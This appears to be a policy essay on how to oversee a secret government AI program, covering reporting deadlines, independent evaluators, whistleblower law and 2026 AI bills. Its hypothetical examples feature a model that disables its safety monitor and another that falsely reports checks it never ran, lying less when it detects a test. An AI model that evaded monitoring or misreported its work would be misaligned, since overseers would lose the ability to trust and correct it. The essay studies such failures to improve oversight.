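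The way a safety report is delivered matters as much as its timing. At least as of 1979, CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, used automated equipment to deliver each message to all its recipients simultaneously. A safety report could likewise go to the program's head, the inspector general and the congressional committees at once, so that nobody could soften it on the way. But only the National Security Agency could release a CRITIC message, so whoever ran a similar system for AI could still hold a report back.

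Suppose the program had to send a first notice within 72 hours and a full report within 14 days. An engineer could write the first notice in one sentence, saying that the model disabled its monitor 4 times in 50 trials and nobody yet knows why. A manager could still evade the deadline by calling the result inconclusive, or by briefing a few senior legislators orally, which would leave them no record to check later. Requiring written reports would help, and so would numbering every test run, because an inspector could then notice if one was missing.

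The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters if national security requires it. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, which makes it hard to hide that something is wrong, but blocking the investigation can still delay finding out what.

A named official should have to accept or reject each warning in writing by a set date. Officials who could have taken the SRAM-A missile off alert had the facts for years, so deadlines for reports wouldn't have fixed the problem.

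### Evaluators who answer to someone else

Congress tried a version of this at the nuclear weapons plants in 1988, when it created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's cleared experts inspect the plants and publish their recommendations, except for classified material, and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject each one. The board can't order repairs, but it has shown that outsiders can report regularly on the safety of secret sites without revealing weapon designs. An agency can still resist such oversight, as the Department of Energy did in 2018 when it issued an order restricting the board's access to information and facilities. Congress had to strengthen the board's rights the following year.

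The arrangement for testing private AI models has less separation of roles. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and don't depend on money from AI companies.

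That would improve tests of private models, but it would work less well for a program run by the Pentagon, which sponsors several of the centres named in the article. Those centres would be judging the work of the department that pays them. Evaluators of a state program would need money from Congress or from a department with no stake in the result.

They would also need legal standing. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, has strong technical staff, but nobody in government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May 2026 the department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with three companies, and the next month officials halted CAISI's public reports. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the unit's role into law.

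A statute makes an evaluator harder, but not impossible, to silence. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A program's head can also undermine evaluators less openly, by giving them access too late to matter or showing them a version of the model that staff have already corrected. Evaluators could counter the latter by choosing test records at random from the program's own logs.

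### Staff who hold secret evidence

If the reports never arrive, someone like the engineer may be the only person who can reveal the failure. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets intelligence employees and contractors lawfully report an "urgent concern" to Congress. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or passes it on inaccurately, the employee can go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow directions on how to protect the secrets.

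The best-known test of this route came in 2019, with a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found it credible within the 14 days allowed. But the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after the Justice Department advised that it was not an "urgent concern", because it did not involve an intelligence activity under the director's authority. The route still worked, mainly because the inspector general persisted and told the committees that a complaint existed. Congress received it 44 days after the employee filed it, instead of within 21. Trump removed the inspector general the following April.

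The same definition could exclude the engineer. A failed monitor at the National Security Agency might count as a serious problem in an intelligence activity, while the same failure at an Energy Department laboratory might not. The definition also covers deliberately withholding an important fact about an intelligence activity from Congress, so the engineer's best complaint might be about what the manager withheld.

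The 1998 law gave employees a way to report problems but little protection if they used it. In 2012 President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19 forbade agencies to retaliate against employees who used approved channels, including by taking away their security clearances, without which an engineer can't do the job. An employee who loses an internal review can ask for a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Congress put much of this protection into law in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. In 2016 a panel found that the National Security Agency's own inspector general had retaliated against an employee. The inspector general appealed, but the finding is still a reason not to rely on one trusted official.

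An inspector general who isn't on a compartment's access list can't lawfully read the engineer's evidence, so the law should automatically put the inspector general and a few staff on every list. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a dissenter stay anonymous by using a representative, but that offers little protection when only 30 people know about the monitor.

The newer AI whistleblower bills deal mainly with private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it does not appear to have become law. The Great American AI Act, a House draft, would have barred AI developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, dropped the protection in its July version. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls the omission odd because the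 bill would let any employee report incidents confidentially but would not stop the employer from firing them.

California has gone further with SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies and holds the companies to their own safety commitments. But according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the state has no systematic way to check whether they comply, so it must rely on tips, news reports and the attorney general's suspicions. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI, a coalition asked the Senate for mandatory independent audits and mentioned whistleblower protection only as a further measure that deserved attention.

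### Shorter secrets, penalties and a statute

Findings about safeguards could become public after six months, rather than 25 years, unless an official outside the program renewed the secrecy in writing and explained what harm disclosure would still cause. The automatic expiry is the important part, because review alone may achieve little, as China's yearly reviews suggest.

The American 25-year rule also makes secrecy end by default, but it has left a huge backlog. A program could evade a six-month rule by giving the same justification for every renewal, unless the outside official had enough staff, and few enough requests, to read each one.

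Penalties have the worst record. Presidents have threatened them for decades, but there is almost no sign that agencies use them. In September, Harper suggested in the piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Congress fine the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify and pay staff who successfully challenge a marking. Paying challengers is probably the better idea, because it gives people inside the agency a reason to object.

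Neither would catch the manager if the engineer's memo really meets the damage test. It would be easier to punish a missed reporting deadline, because an investigator would only need to compare two dates and wouldn't have to decide whether the secrecy was justified or what the manager was thinking.

The Government Secrecy Act grew out of the Moynihan Commission and began as identical bills in both houses on 7 May 1997. According to *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998), the bills would have made officials weigh the public benefit of disclosure against the need for protection. They set normal limits of 10 and 30 years on secrecy, with a small exception for longer periods, and stated that nothing in them authorised anyone to withhold information from Congress.

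A Senate committee strengthened the bill in June 1998. Its version would have required a written justification for derivative decisions as well as original ones, so the engineer could not have just cited the guide. It would also have moved ISOO into the Executive Office of the President and given it more power. But it would have barred courts from reviewing classification decisions and made the president the final judge of appeals, a serious weakness for a program the president had championed.

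Relyea set out other objections, including that the bill defined national security only as "the national defense or foreign relations", which excludes very little. Some might also argue that Congress was intruding on the president's authority. Supporters replied that Congress had already legislated on nuclear secrets and intelligence sources without a constitutional challenge. Senate leaders of both parties co-sponsored the bill in March 1998, but it never became law.

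### The bills of late 2026

Congress was considering three major AI safety bills in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills were written for private companies, so they would do much less about a failure in the government's own program.

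The July text of the FRONTIER Act is the most detailed on who would receive which information. A new under secretary of commerce would receive reports of "critical safety incidents", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). State attorneys general could opt in to receive some reports, so officials outside the federal executive branch would also have some of the information. The bill itself, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. They could redact what they publish, and the under secretary could set standards for justifying the redactions.

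The bill counts a model's deception of its developer as an incident if the model was trying to defeat controls or monitoring and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points out that the earlier Great American AI Act draft left out deception, though state laws included it. But the July text excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". The engineer's memo describes a safety test, so a developer could argue that it need not report 4 disabled monitors in 50 trials.

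A state program would probably be exempt for other reasons too. The U.S. House bill places its main duties on developers with more than $50 million in revenue over three years, and a defence ministry's laboratory has no sales. The bill also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". A private contractor might still be covered, but could argue that its military work falls under this exclusion.

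The July bill went to House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

Targeted News Service reported that Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. It would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Its sponsors also promise incident reporting and more transparency, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

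Embedded evaluators would be the strongest of these measures against a company that hides a failure, because they would see results as they appeared. They would be weaker against a government, since they would work for the commerce secretary, who serves the same president as the head of a state AI program. To cover such a program, Congress would have to name it and require the evaluators to report to its own committees as well. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, Hashim and colleagues warn, by which time a state program might have replaced its model several times.

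### One finding, three documents

Consider the state program's deceptive model, which falsely claimed to have run a check on 14 of 200 pieces of software. Suppose that half the tasks contained signs of a test, and that the model lied in 2 of those and in 12 of the others. The program could divide the finding like this:

| Document | Readers | Contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Everyone | The model falsely reported checks in 12 percent of the tasks that did not look like tests, and staff no longer rely on its checks | 30 days, or up to 90 if outside overseers agree that forces still depend on the model |
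| Overseers' report | The inspector general, cleared legislators and their staff, outside evaluators | Which systems relied on the checks, who learned of the fault and when, what officials had told Congress, where the testers disagreed, and the planned repair | First notice in 72 hours, full report in 14 days |
| Technical annex | Staff making the repair and the outside evaluators | The signs the model recognised, the test materials, and details of secret military tasks | With the full report; secrecy ends after six months unless renewed |

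The obvious number for the public statement is 7 percent (14 out of 200). That is true but would make the model look safer than it is, because the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. The outside evaluators should therefore compare the statement with the annex and publish one sentence saying whether the statement gives a fair picture. METR's public review of Anthropic's risk report served a similar purpose.

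The overseers' report contains a lot that would embarrass a manager but little that would help an attacker. If officials withheld it from cleared legislators but shared the far more dangerous annex with a contractor, they would have trouble explaining this as caution.

### Leaks, rivals and unwritten memos

More readers mean more chances of a leak. If 30 people could read the annex and each was equally likely to leak it, adding five outside evaluators would raise the risk by about a sixth. That added risk is real, but most legislators would not need the annex. The people who already have access aren't necessarily safer, as the cipher clerk who betrayed VENONA showed. A protected channel may also prevent some leaks by giving staff an alternative to calling a reporter.

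Publishing failures could also help rivals. An enemy might exploit a fault before the program repairs it, so the public statement can wait until the repair is done. Rivals could also learn which training methods to avoid, and that would still help them after the repair. But a misaligned model in a rival country could harm people everywhere, so a government may sometimes want its rivals to know. The overseers could decide case by case, as long as the possible help to rivals doesn't become a reason to keep the finding from the overseers themselves.

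The hardest objection to answer is that researchers will stop writing down bad news. The Air Force made a version of this argument about accident inquiries in the *Reynolds* case. An engineer who knows that legislators will read every memo may describe a failure only in conversation, or avoid running the test.

Software can automatically record test results and send them to the outside evaluators, and fixed triggers can make some tests compulsory. Neither captures engineers' hunches, which may be the earliest warnings. Aviation offers a better model for those. Since the 1970s, American pilots have usually been able to avoid a penalty for an accidental violation by promptly reporting it to a confidential system run by NASA. An AI program could protect engineers who report their own mistakes and keep their names out of the overseers' report, but it should not protect a manager who fails to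 pass the engineers' reports on.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

No government has tried these remedies on a secret AI program, so the ranking relies on older programs and on AI companies.

| Rank | Remedy | Evidence from past use |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluators outside the program | Moderate: the nuclear safety board has published for decades, and the interagency panel often overrules agencies on declassification |
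| 2 | Separating the danger from the detail | Moderate to weak: the Drell panel did it well, but by choice |
| 3 | Protected channels for staff | Mixed: the 2019 complaint reached Congress, but late, and the inspector general who pressed it lost his job |
| 4 | Reports with fixed deadlines | Mixed: the same complaint missed its deadline, and inspectors general seldom use their seven-day power |
| 5 | Short terms with forced review | Weak: the 25-year rule releases records far too slowly to help, and six months is untested |
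| 6 | A general classification statute | Very weak: Congress never passed one |
| 7 | Penalties for overclassification | Poor: decades of threats with almost no sign of use |

A remedy can rank low and still be important. Penalties rank last because officials had the power to impose them and didn't, while the statute ranks low because nobody has tried it. The higher-ranked remedies would still need some law to make them last, since a president who creates an outside evaluator by executive order can abolish it the same way.
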